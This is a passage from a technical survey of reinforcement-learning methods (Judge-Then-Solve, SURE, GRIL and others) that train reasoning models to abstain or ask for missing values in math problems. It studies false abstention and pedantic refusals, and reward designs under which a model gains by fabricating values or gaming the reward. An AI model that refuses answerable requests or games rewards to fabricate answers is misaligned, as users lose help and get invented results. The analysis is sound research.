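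Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users leave out needed information. If a fabricated answer and a needless refusal do equal harm, the DeepSeek model does better with JTS than with plain training only when more than 16% of requests lack information. For the Qwen model, the threshold is 33%. If a fabricated answer is ten times as bad, the thresholds fall to about 2% and 5%. A weight of ten or more is easy to defend for medical questions, which Gu and colleagues have in mind, but harder to justify for homework help.

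The training mixture may cause some of the false abstentions. Suppose that half of the training problems lack a value, and the model learns to abstain when the chance of a missing value is at least 66%. It will then abstain on problems whose features are at least 1.9 times as common among incomplete problems as among complete ones. If only 5% of real requests lack a value, a problem right at that threshold has a 9% chance of being incomplete. A model that still abstains on such borderline problems will be wrong about most of them.

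A second source is that a verdict learned on one kind of problem can spread to the other. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this in models that judge whether a program is correct and begin each answer with the verdict. When the reward for exposing a buggy program was high, two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct by the end, down from 80% and 74%. In another run, trained only on buggy programs, the share fell from 80% to zero within 30 updates. JTS training includes complete problems and penalizes refusing them, which presumably limited the spread to a few percent.

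Che and colleagues got a much worse result with trivia questions. Their models had to choose between answering and refusing with the first token, and the training questions were hard enough that answering all of them lost points on average. Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had almost stopped answering questions it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer.

JTS shouldn't collapse like this as long as always answering earns more reward than always refusing. By the same algebra, that holds until about two-thirds of the training problems are unanswerable, or about half if GRPO's division cancels the penalty. A developer who adds many incomplete problems to the training set could exceed that share.

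Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply a cutoff only when the model is in use. The developer could then lower the cutoff for users who rarely leave anything out, so that the model declines fewer of their questions. JTS would need retraining to allow this. In their trivia tests, this confidence training increased both accuracy and the share of questions answered. They haven't tried it on problems with missing values, where the model would also have to give a low score to a confidently stated fabrication.

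### What counts as a failure in training

GPT-4o, which assigns rewards during training, counts either a number or a formula with variables as an answer. If the model concludes ANSWERABLE and gives the worker's pay as 75 + 12h, it earns a reward of 2, the same as for inventing 4 hours and reporting $123. If it concludes UNANSWERABLE and then offers the formula to help the user, GPT-4o may count that as an answer too, and the total reward drops to 1. The safest response is to refuse and name the missing value without giving a formula. Tong and colleagues designed their rewards to encourage conditional answers and requests for information as well as abstention.

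The choice of which unstated assumptions count as standard, rather than invented, also affects what the model learns. One of Gu and colleagues' examples asks for the probability that all three distances between points on a circle are less than its radius. The JTS model abstains because the question doesn't specify how the points are chosen or whether distance is measured along the arc. The test counts this as correct, but many mathematicians would assume uniformly random points and straight-line distances, and might find the refusal pedantic.

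### Plain training and hard problems that have answers

Gu and colleagues tested the models trained with plain reinforcement learning on Omni-MATH, using 50 problems from each of nine difficulty levels. They don't report the same test for JTS.

| Model | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Average tokens | Unproductive hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4% → 86.9% | 44,000 → 34,800 | −40.0% |
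| DeepSeek | 76.7% → 77.8% | 25,300 → 24,400 | −27.8% |

Qwen solved two more problems and DeepSeek five more, so the share of solvable problems they solved probably didn't meaningfully change. Results improved at some levels and got worse at others. The largest gain, from 80% to 86% for Qwen at one level, is three problems out of 50.

The change in the models' style is clearer. A judge model read one solution per problem and counted the places where the solving model doubted itself without making progress, such as a "But wait" that leads back to an earlier point. Qwen's count fell partly because its traces were shorter, but hesitation per token also fell by about a quarter in both models.

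Training on missing-premise problems may have taught the models to stop repeating the same reasoning, as the researchers suggest. Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems might have had the same effect, but they didn't run that control.

### When the gap appears only after partial solving

An early verdict suits the pay problem because listing what the calculation needs reveals the missing hours. Such a list doesn't reveal every gap. Suppose a shop charges $12 for 3 pens and 2 notebooks, and $36 for 9 pens and 6 notebooks, and the problem asks for the price of a pen. There are two unknown prices and two totals, so an audit that only counts them would return ANSWERABLE. But the second purchase is three times the first, so it adds no information, and a pen could cost $2 or $3, for example.

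An early audit can also mistake an answerable problem for an unanswerable one. Suppose a driver goes to a town at 30 miles per hour and returns at 60, and the problem asks for the average speed for the whole trip. The distance isn't given, but it cancels out, and the answer is 40 miles per hour. A model that has to judge answerability before doing the algebra might refuse to answer.

The JTS reward makes a mistaken ANSWERABLE verdict hard to correct. Suppose the model judges the pen problem ANSWERABLE, starts solving it, finds that the two equations are the same, and abstains. Its final answer contradicts its verdict, so it loses both the consistency reward and the task reward and gets a total of 1. If it makes up a price instead, it gets 2. It can't revise the verdict, because the format check rejects any trace with more than one verdict block. When a gap shows up late, the reward therefore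 favors inventing a value, which JTS is meant to prevent.

A longer audit could avoid this, since the format lets the model work through the equations before it reaches a verdict. But the two sample audits in Gu and colleagues' paper are only a few sentences long, and the trained models' complete responses to unanswerable questions average about 350 tokens. The paper doesn't report whether audits get longer on harder problems.

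Gaps that become apparent only during solving are common in competition mathematics. For *ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), experts with at least a master's degree in a technical field rated how hard it was to see that each altered problem was unsolvable. They judged that 302 of the 537 problems with a condition removed (56%) required step-by-step reasoning, and that the flaw in the rest was obvious. Among the AIME problems, 43 of 67 required such reasoning. A quick inventory of the givens will therefore often not be enough, though an audit that includes reasoning might still find the gap.

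The high abstention rates that Gu and colleagues report don't establish that JTS would work on a hard problem with a hidden gap. The collection that supplied the training data has only 58 altered competition problems, and the Omni-MATH test used complete problems.

Letting a model judge answerability late doesn't solve the problem by itself. Peng, Chen and colleagues tested three leading models of late 2025 on AIME problems with hidden contradictions, without requiring an early verdict. Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the intact problems but detected only 21.2% of the contradictory ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 40.3%, and GPT-5.1 at low effort detected 42.5%. Gemini 3 could report that a task had no solution, since it detected at least 90% of impossible puzzles, such as mazes and number grids, in every set. On the AIME problems, it usually either missed the contradiction or found it and answered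 anyway. Contradictions differ from missing values, but both can stay hidden until the solver is well into the problem.

*REIN* (2026) moves the judgment to the end. The model first reasons its way to a draft answer, then writes a reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and finally either answers or says that it doesn't know. Its GRPO rewards depend on the final answer and on whether the model judged the draft correctly. The model has to generate a full solution every time, whereas with JTS it can stop after a few sentences. The reflection would come after the algebra had exposed the gap in the pen problem. On the pay problem, the model would already have assumed 4 weekend hours and would have to recognize that it had made up that number.

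## Training with rewards that control reasoning length

Judge-Then-Solve uses a fixed format to stop a model from reasoning on after it notices a missing value. A reward that penalizes long traces can serve the same purpose without a fixed format. In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues published such a reward, SURE (Sufficiency-aware Reasoning Efficiency). Models trained with it abstained more often and wrote traces that were 44% shorter. But a reward that ignored length raised abstention about as much and barely shortened the traces, so shorter reasoning does not seem to be the main cause of the improvement in abstention.

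### Why length might matter

Reinforcement learning can make reasoning traces longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that PPO, under certain settings, favors longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive, because it averages the loss over all the tokens in a response. If wrong answers receive a negative reward, a model therefore learns to write more on problems it can't solve. It may also do this on problems that are unsolvable because a value is missing.

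A smaller token allowance sometimes increases abstention, as it did for s1.1 on UMWP. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same trend in the Llama model distilled from R1. On factual questions, however, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found no consistent trend. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less when it reasoned longer, mainly because it declined more questions. On one test, longer reasoning caused new hallucinations in gpt-oss-20b, 95% of them on questions it had previously declined.

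Shorter responses can also accompany more abstention simply because a response that abstains needs no calculation. A model that abstains more will therefore write less on average, even if its training doesn't reward short responses.

### Three ways to penalize length

The rewards differ in which text they penalize:

- A plain length penalty subtracts a little for every token, whatever the problem and whatever the outcome.
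- The length term in Judge-Then-Solve applies only to failed responses. It favors shorter ones if the problem lacks a value and longer ones if the problem is complete.
- SURE penalizes only the reasoning that comes after the trace first states that something is missing.

The plain length penalty lowers the reward for a correct 4,000-token solution to a hard, complete problem. Judge-Then-Solve does not penalize that solution, and SURE does so only if a sentence in it looks like a report of missing information.

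### How SURE scores a response

1. The model receives a problem and a prompt that warns it that information may be missing and tells it to stop immediately if so. It writes a complete response.
2. A program splits the trace into sentences at punctuation marks.
3. As in the researchers' study of trace timing, a judge model labels each sentence by whether it reports missing information, but only in the first 1,000 tokens. A sentence counts even if it also proposes an assumption, as in "The weekend hours aren't given, so I'll use 4."
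4. The program records the position k of the first sentence that counts and the total number of sentences n.
5. The judge decides whether the final response is right, which means a correct answer to an answerable problem or an abstention on an unanswerable one.

The reward is then

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · acc − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

where acc is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The fraction is the share of the trace that follows the first mention of the gap. If no sentence counts, the program sets it to 0.

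Tsvilodub and colleagues compare SURE with a reward for accuracy alone (r = acc) and with a plain length penalty, which subtracts 0.0001 for each token after the first 200 for the 4-billion-parameter models and after the first 512 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The next table applies all three to the pay problem, assuming that each sentence is 30 tokens long and that any mention of the missing hours comes in sentence 10 of the trace.

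| Weekend hours | Response | Accuracy only | Plain length penalty | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Notes the gap, stops after 12 sentences, abstains | 1 | 0.984 | 0.917 |
| Missing | Notes the gap, continues for 40 sentences, abstains | 1 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| Missing | Never mentions the gap, answers $123 after 40 sentences | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Missing | Notes the gap, assumes 4 hours, answers $123 after 40 sentences | 0 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
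| Given | Answers $111 after 40 sentences | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

SURE creates a much larger reward gap between quick and slow abstentions than the plain penalty does. However, it also gives a response that fabricates a value four times as much reward if the response doesn't mention that the value is missing. Suppose all eight responses to a problem fabricate the missing hours and half of them mention that the hours are missing. The average reward is 0.3125, so GRPO makes those four responses less likely and the other four more likely. Under the accuracy-only reward, the model would learn nothing from this group.

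The researchers point out that a model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in the 4-billion-parameter models the first mention stayed at about the same place, and in the larger model it moved earlier. Counting the traces that mention a gap at all, before and after training, would show whether the models had learned to leave it out.

The problems used for training came from AbstentionBench and GSM-Q, with complete problems from GSM8K. About 60% of the training problems were unanswerable, so a model that couldn't tell them from the answerable ones would score best on accuracy by always abstaining. With this mix and no added penalty for false abstention, all three rewards encourage abstention, regardless of how they treat length.

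### SURE against the simpler rewards

The paper's abstract reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, but its results section reports 17.5 percentage points. The larger number may be an average over all three rewards, since it appears in a passage about all of them. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points with SURE, 2 with the accuracy-only reward and 9 with the plain length penalty.

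The next table gives results by model on grade-school math. Each cell shows the abstention rate on unanswerable problems, then accuracy on answerable ones.

| Model | Accuracy only | Plain length penalty | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 69.1% / 75.2% | 71.1% / 72.5% | 79.2% / 72.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 71.8% / 73.8% | 66.0% / 73.0% | 61.1% / 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.8% / 76.8% | 87.2% / 62.8% | 72.6% / 76.2% |
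| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.8% / 78.6% | 69.2% / 68.2% | 63.0% / 70.6% |

SURE produced the most abstention only in the Phi model. In the other three models, the accuracy-only reward did better on both measures, although the difference for Qwen was less than a point.

These accuracies are suspiciously low for grade-school math. The paper also reports that earlier checkpoints from the SURE runs of the three smaller models solved 92% to 95% of the answerable problems, compared with 72% to 76% at the end of training. Either the later training seriously damaged the models' ability to answer, which would contradict the paper's claim that they kept it, or the two sets of figures come from different questions.

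SURE looks like the cautious option on AbstentionBench, which covers much more than math. The table averages results across the three smaller models and separates subjective questions and questions with false premises from the rest.

| Training | Abstention, subjective or false premise | Abstention, other | Accuracy, subjective or false premise | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
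| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Plain length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |

SURE raised abstention about half as much as the other rewards did, but it did not lower accuracy. The models may have become better at judging when to abstain, or they may have shifted less toward abstaining overall. Plotting abstention against false abstention for each reward at several points in training would help distinguish these explanations.

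Accuracy can also hide false abstentions. In a separate test, the Qwen model trained with SURE declined 18.4% of answerable questions and 83.4% of unanswerable ones. The probe method that inserts an instruction during the reasoning did worse on both, declining 33.3% of answerable questions and 79.2% of unanswerable ones. The untrained model already declined 79.4% of unanswerable questions, because the prompt told it to stop if anything was missing.

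The clearest difference between the rewards is in length:

| Training | Trace tokens, unanswerable | Trace tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 |
| Plain length penalty | 243 | 275 |

The accuracy-only reward greatly increased abstention but shortened traces for unanswerable questions by only 7%, so a model can learn to abstain while still reasoning at length. Adding the plain length penalty to the same accuracy reward cut the traces by at least three-quarters but did not change abstention on AbstentionBench. On grade-school math, adding the penalty raised Qwen's score by 14 points, lowered Nemotron's by 6 and made little difference to the other two models.

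For a developer who wants only more abstention, these results favor the simplest reward. SURE produces shorter responses, but its extra training compute partly offsets that advantage, since a judge has to label the sentences of every trace. The Phi run took 356 GPU hours, compared with 302 for the accuracy-only reward and 201 for the plain penalty.

### The length term in Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues added a length term after noticing that plain reinforcement learning had shortened responses to unanswerable questions. They took this as a sign that the model already partly associated short traces with successful abstention. The term first rescales the length L of each failed response to between 0 and 1, relative to the shortest and longest failures of the same kind in the batch:

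L̃ = (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

A response receives 0.2(0.5 − L̃) if it fails to abstain on a problem with a missing value, and 0.2(L̃ − 0.5) if it fails to answer a complete problem correctly. Successful responses receive 0. The term always lies between −0.1 and +0.1. For example, if three fabricated answers are 400, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens long, they get +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Wrong answers of those lengths to complete problems would get −0.1, 0 and +0.1.

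A length reward of a tenth of a point is small beside the other rewards, but standard GRPO can magnify it. If all eight responses to a problem fabricate a value in the same way, their rewards differ only because of length. With rewards spread evenly from 1.9 to 2.1, the standard deviation is about 0.065, and dividing by it gives the shortest fabrication an advantage of about +1.5. The model then learns to fabricate in fewer tokens instead of learning to abstain.

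The next table shows what the term and the judgment block each contributed. All three versions had a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Version | Detection | Abstention | Tokens, unanswerable | False abstention | Tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Length term, no judgment block | 67.9% | 61.1% | 800 | 2.3% | 1,459 |
| | Judgment block, no length term | 80.5% | 79.7% | 522 | 5.9% | 1,573 |
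| | Both | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 7.6% | 845 |
| Qwen | Length term, no judgment block | 78.0% | 69.2% | 437 | 1.6% | 935 |
| | Judgment block, no length term | 70.3% | 67.7% | 694 | 4.1% | 1,658 |
| | Both | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 5.3% | 810 |

Adding the length term to the judgment block raised abstention from 79.7% to 88.5% in DeepSeek and from 67.7% to 72.4% in Qwen. The term is meant to stop a model from continuing to reason after it detects a missing value, but DeepSeek already abstained after 99.1% of its detections without the term, so almost all of its improvement came from detecting more missing values. In Qwen, a little under half of the improvement came from abstaining more often after a detection. It isn't obvious why a preference for short failures should help a model detect missing values. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

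False abstention also rose, by 1.7 points in DeepSeek and 1.2 points in Qwen. If 50 of every 1,000 requests lacked a value, then with the term, DeepSeek would correctly abstain about 4 more times and falsely abstain about 16 more times.

The version without a judgment block better tests whether length control can replace an early verdict. With DeepSeek, length control is a poor substitute, because the model abstained 27 points less often than under the full method. With Qwen, the difference was only 3.2 points, and the simpler version falsely abstained on answerable questions 3.7 points less often. It also detected more gaps than the full method, though it acted on only 88.7% of them. If a fabricated answer and a needless refusal do equal harm, the judgment block is worth adding to Qwen only when more than half of all requests lack information.

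The paper doesn't report abstention results for when only the length term is added to plain reinforcement learning. An appendix describes a small length bonus in the plain baseline, although the main text omits it.

### Length control that doesn't teach abstention

If shorter reasoning made models abstain, methods designed only to shorten reasoning should make them abstain more often. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. L1 uses reinforcement learning to make a model keep to a requested length, Thinkless trains it to choose when to reason at length, and O1-Pruner fine-tunes it to cut redundant reasoning. Another method trains a model to prefer answers that are both shorter and better.

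| Base model | Method | Recognizes missing answer | Average trace tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 | 51.0% → 34.6% | 1,125 → 395 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2% → 36.4% | 487 → 691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 | 60.2% → 56.4% | 373 → 362 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 75.8% → 79.0% | 523 → 373 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 67.4% → 73.0% | 497 → 383 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Preference training | 68.4% → 75.2% | 398 → 546 |

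L1 reduced abstention by 16 points in a small model and raised it by 3 in a larger one. Two of the methods lengthened reasoning traces on these questions, and abstention fell sharply with one and rose with the other. Model size may matter, since both 1.5-billion-parameter models became much worse at abstaining, but the methods differ too much to be sure. The test also has no answerable questions, so the models that improved may also abstain more often on questions that can be answered.

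Together with the accuracy-only results, this is fairly strong evidence that shortening a model's reasoning doesn't by itself make the model abstain. The reward's definition of success matters more. The Judge-Then-Solve ablation doesn't rule out a smaller effect from shortening when training already rewards abstention. *BARREL* (2025) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's factual reliability from 39.33% to 61.48%, but it teaches concise reasoning and admitting ignorance at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much brevity contributed.

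### Hard problems that need long reasoning

With a plain length penalty, a model can earn more by giving up than by solving the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, less α for each token, and an immediate wrong answer earns about 0. *PACE* (2026) shows that a correct solution of L tokens then earns more than the wrong answer only if α < 1/L. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also objects that fixed penalties can outweigh the reward for a long, correct solution.

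The limit for the smaller models is 10,200 tokens with the penalty that Tsvilodub and colleagues used. Their training capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so a correct answer always earned more than an immediate wrong one. However, the penalty for a 4,000-token attempt is 0.38, so a model with less than a 38% chance of solving the problem earns more on average by declining at once. The penalty would be far too high for competition problems, since Gu and colleagues' Qwen model averaged 44,000 tokens on Omni-MATH before training.

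Several methods reduce the length penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct responses by a power of the share of sampled responses that are correct, so the penalty nearly disappears when few are correct. This protects hard problems, but impossible problems can have the same low success rate. If a model almost always invents the weekend hours, its success rate on the pay problem is close to zero, and a rare correct abstention could be very long and lose almost no reward.

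SURE avoids this confusion by using a judge to read the trace, but it depends on that judge's accuracy. The judge is instructed to flag any remark that a value is unknown, and solutions to complete problems often contain one, such as "The price of a pen is unknown, so call it x." Suppose the judge flags sentence 10 of a complete problem's solution. Declining to answer after 12 sentences earns a reward of 0.417. Continuing to sentence 40 earns more on average only if the model has at least a 58% chance of answering correctly, or 78% for a 200-sentence solution. Mistakes like this may help explain why SURE shortened traces on answerable questions by 35%, while the accuracy-only reward left their length unchanged.

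Adding the Judge-Then-Solve length term roughly halved the length of responses to answerable questions in both models. The term should in principle protect hard problems, because it favors longer responses among failed attempts at complete problems. But most responses to the answerable questions were correct and so received no length reward, which suggests that the models learned to be brief on incomplete problems and carried this over to complete ones. Accuracy hardly changed, but most of these problems didn't need very long solutions, and training capped responses at 8,192 tokens.

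Shortening responses somewhat may be harmless. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared accuracy at different response lengths for three Qwen3 models and found that length mattered mainly on questions a model sometimes gets right, where responses of about average length were most accurate. Length made little difference on questions the model almost always or almost never solved. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K with a length penalty. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, the models' responses became only slightly shorter and their accuracy improved.

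A model should also be able to reason for longer when a user asks it to. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this with a prompt that called the task very important and asked for detailed reasoning. On answerable questions, the smaller models trained with SURE added 134 tokens, close to the 160 that the untrained models added, while those trained with the plain penalty added 91. However, the SURE models added far more on unanswerable questions, 354 tokens, even though these had no solution to find.

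## Training the model to ask for the missing value

At best, the training methods so far teach a model to say that the weekend hours are missing from the pay problem, so the user still doesn't know the worker's weekly pay. If the model asks for the hours instead, the user can supply them and the model can finish the calculation. To train a model to ask, researchers build a simulated user, a program or second language model that holds the deleted information and answers the model's questions. Small models that almost never asked for missing values have learned this way to ask about most of them. But the simulated users are more helpful than many real people, and most of the studies don't measure how much work the questions create.

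### GRIL: report the gap, receive the value, solve

Qiu and colleagues call their method GRIL (Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning). Half of its training problems are complete, and the other half have had a sentence deleted. The model has up to four turns. For an incomplete problem, an episode works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning, then puts either a solution or the words "insufficient information" in the answer field.
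2. If it gives a solution, the program replies that the answer is incorrect and tells it to try again.
3. If it writes "insufficient information", the program confirms that a premise was missing and supplies the deleted sentence.
4. The model solves the completed problem.

If the model reports a gap in a complete problem, the program tells it that nothing is missing and applies a penalty.

In one incomplete problem, a model must find the sum of the remainders when an unspecified integer is divided by 3 and by 5. Before training, the model answered 15 four times in a row, although the program rejected every attempt. After training, it wrote "insufficient information", was told that the integer leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15, and correctly answered 3.

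The program checks only the answer field, so the model never has to ask a specific question. On the pay problem, the model would receive the weekend hours even if it had written in its trace that the hourly rate was missing. GRIL is therefore closer to training the model to abstain and then try again than to training it to ask good questions.

### What the GRIL reward favors

If the base rewards are 1, an incomplete problem earns

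R = 0.3 · 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 · s

where n is the number of turns before the model reports the gap, and s is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If it never reports the gap, it earns 0. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1 and a needless request costs 2. For the pay problem, this gives:

| Weekend hours | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Asks at once, then solves | 1.0 |
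| Missing | Invents a value, asks on the next turn, then solves | 0.85 |
| Missing | Asks at once, then miscalculates | 0.3 |
| Missing | Invents a value on every turn | 0 |
| Given | Answers correctly at once | 1 |
| Given | Asks needlessly, then answers correctly | −1 |

Inventing a value first lowers the reward by only 0.15 if the model asks after the rejection. If p is the probability that a value is missing, asking first has a higher expected reward than guessing first only if 0.15p > 2(1 − p), so the model must be at least 93% sure that a value is missing. For a model that would never ask after a rejection, the cutoff is 67%. Qiu and colleagues argue that their reward makes asking the only optimal action on incomplete problems, but this assumes that the model can already tell which problems are incomplete.

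The rejection is also a clue that a value is missing. In the paper's pseudocode, any answer to a complete problem ends the episode, so the model would get the message to try again only when the problem is incomplete. A real user who doesn't know the worker's pay can't reject an answer of $123. Sending the same message after wrong answers to complete problems would remove the clue.

The trained models probably didn't depend much on extra turns. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 2.9 turns on incomplete problems. The average would have been about 2.8 if every success had taken the minimum of two turns and every failure had used all four, so most successes probably began with the model reporting the missing value. Detection also stayed high when the researchers allowed fewer turns.

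### GRIL's results

The next table covers 865 GSM8K problems, each with a sentence removed. Each cell gives the share of gaps detected, then the share of problems eventually solved. The supervised baseline learned from dialogues that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

| Model | Untrained | Instruction only | Supervised | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% / 1.8% | 45.7% / 21.0% | 64.6% / 31.6% | 90.8% / 61.6% |
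| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% / 20.6% | 81.5% / 54.9% | 90.3% / 62.7% | 88.0% / 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% / 16.0% | 79.2% / 44.6% | 82.4% / 48.4% | 84.6% / 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% / 41.3% | 88.9% / 66.7% | 92.8% / 63.6% | 96.5% / 72.8% |

The rise from 4.6% to 90.8% overstates the effect of training, because GRIL's prompt includes instructions for what to write if information is missing, while the untrained model's prompt includes nothing about that possibility. Compared with the "instruction only" column, which is a fairer baseline, GRIL doubled detection in Qwen2.5-1.5B but added only 5 to 8 percentage points in the other three models. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, detection didn't improve over the instruction (80.4% against 80.8%), although success rose from 43.8% to 49.3%.

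GRIL also made the models better at using the missing value once they received it. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 37.3% of the problems in which it had detected the gap, compared with 52.0% of ordinary GSM8K problems. After training, it solved 66.9% and 69.7%, so receiving a problem in two parts no longer lowered its accuracy much. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for gaps also made the models reason more carefully about complete problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on math might have had the same effect, but they don't report a control that tests this.

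Responses became shorter in most models, falling from 810 to 479 tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 1,269 tokens after GRIL, below the untrained model's 1,668 but well above the supervised baseline's 832. The researchers, who tested only one model below about a billion parameters, think that models of this size need more text to explain what is missing and to combine information from several turns.

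The extra reward for asking early mainly shortens responses. When the researchers removed the decay, so that a late request was rewarded as much as an early one, responses grew from 472 to 838 tokens and success rose from 61.7% to 65.9%. Detection fell from 93.6% to 89.4%, but that difference could be noise, since three of the paper's tables list detection rates of 90.8%, 93.6% and 95.5% for what appears to be the same default setting.

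On a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's recall rose from 0.419 to 0.861 and its precision from 0.951 to 0.961. The 3-billion-parameter model's recall rose from 0.756 to 0.886 and its precision from 0.968 to 0.981. These figures imply that the share of complete problems on which the model asked needlessly rose from about 2.2% to 3.5% for the smaller model and fell from about 2.5% to 1.7% for the larger one. If only 50 of every 1,000 problems lacked a value, the smaller model would make about 43 justified requests and 33 needless ones, a precision of 56%.

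The researchers also tested the models with a less cooperative simulated user. When the user buried the missing sentence in irrelevant chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 47.2% of the problems, compared with 12.8% before training and 61.6% with clean replies. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 69.7%, up from 51.4%. In another test, the user answered "I don't know" or "Don't ask me", and a response counted as a success if the model stopped without inventing a value. Training raised the success rate from 62.5% to 86.7% in the smaller model but only from 89.1% to 89.5% in the larger one.

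### When the reply depends on the question

*Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user who answers only what the model asks. The user is played by a language model, which is given the original problem and the question asked, and either quotes the relevant words or replies "None". On the pay problem, asking how many hours she works at weekends would get the answer, while asking about her tax rate would get "None".

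In one of their altered problems, Axel has 50 silver pesos, and Anna has twice as many silver pesos and 40 more gold pesos than he has. The question is how many pesos the two have together. Untrained Qwen3-8B asked whether gold and silver pesos were worth the same, was told "No", and answered 150. The missing fact was the number of Axel's gold pesos, and the correct answer was 350. Under GRIL's rules, the program would have supplied that number even though the model hadn't asked for it.

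To build the problems, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 mark the key facts in GSM8K questions, deleted one fact at random from each question, and had the model smooth the wording. DeepSeek-V3 then attempted each problem 16 times with the simulated user. The researchers dropped problems that the model never solved. They also dropped those it answered without asking in more than 12 attempts, because these were probably still answerable, and those it solved after one question in more than 12 attempts, because the gap was too obvious. This left 1,368 test problems, called GSM-MC. A harder set of 1,134, GSM-MCE, also contains misleading details.

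The training uses GRPO. A correct final answer earns 1, any question about an incomplete problem earns another 0.5, and a needless question loses 0.5. This penalty is a quarter of GRIL's, so the model should ask when it is much less certain that a value is missing. If it always solves problems once it has all the values, asking raises its expected reward when it is more than 25% sure that something is missing, or more than 50% sure if a needless question prevents it from earning the reward for a correct answer.

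The table shows results on GSM-MC and on ordinary GSM8K problems, with the Qwen models in thinking mode.

| Model | Training | Asks, value missing | Solves, value missing | Needless questions | Solves complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| | Supervised | 70.5% | 44.2% | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| | Supervised, then reinforcement | 97.0% | 74.0% | 5.9% | 85.8% |
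| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.8% | 44.9% | 0.1% | 94.6% |
| | Supervised | 75.2% | 57.4% | 0.3% | 95.6% |
| | Reinforcement only | 99.1% | 85.5% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 64.1% |
| | Supervised | 86.8% | 31.9% | 30.9% | 48.6% |
| | Supervised, then reinforcement | 96.4% | 74.5% | 12.6% | 75.7% |

Unlike in GRIL's comparison, every model received an instruction to ask for the missing value if the problem was unanswerable, so the gains come from training. The last column counts only the first response, so every needless question also counts as a failure to solve the problem. Needless questions could therefore account for all of Qwen3-8B's 2.3-point loss, and a user who replied to them might still have received the right answer.

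Asking a question doesn't always mean the model has identified what is missing. On the set with misleading details, the trained Qwen3-8B asked questions on 94.8% of the problems but solved only 49.4%. The bonus for asking any question, even an irrelevant one, may contribute to this. The filter also lowers the score because it removed the problems that DeepSeek-V3 usually solved after one question.

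Qwen3-1.7B did worse when Wang and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on the same amount of unfiltered data. It asked needless questions on 9.8% of complete problems instead of 5.5%, and its success on GSM-MC fell from 62.1% to 57.1%. Some of the unfiltered problems were presumably still answerable, so the model received a bonus for asking about them.

The skill also carried over to harder mathematics. On competition problems from Fan and colleagues' missing-premise collection, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 59.6%, up from 17.3%. The test is small, so the difference is only about 22 problems.

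### Learning to ask from written examples

Huang and colleagues used no simulated user when they trained a model to ask for missing information. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10,800 DeepSeek-R1 responses, which were either correct solutions to complete problems or clarification questions about incomplete ones. They trained one version on the final responses alone and another on R1's reasoning traces as well. The table compares both versions with the official Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The prompt instructed all three models to ask if they needed information. Each cell gives the result on MATH 500 problems, then on Omni-MATH problems.

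| Model | Asks about a missing premise | Needless questions | Solves complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on responses only | 78.4% / 77.9% | 4.1% / 13.2% | 73.4% / 41.1% |
| Trained on traces and responses | 57.4% / 56.7% | 1.2% / 7.5% | 80.8% / 54.9% |
| Official Qwen3-8B | 51.6% / 45.8% | 0.0% / 5.3% | 97.5% / 83.7% |

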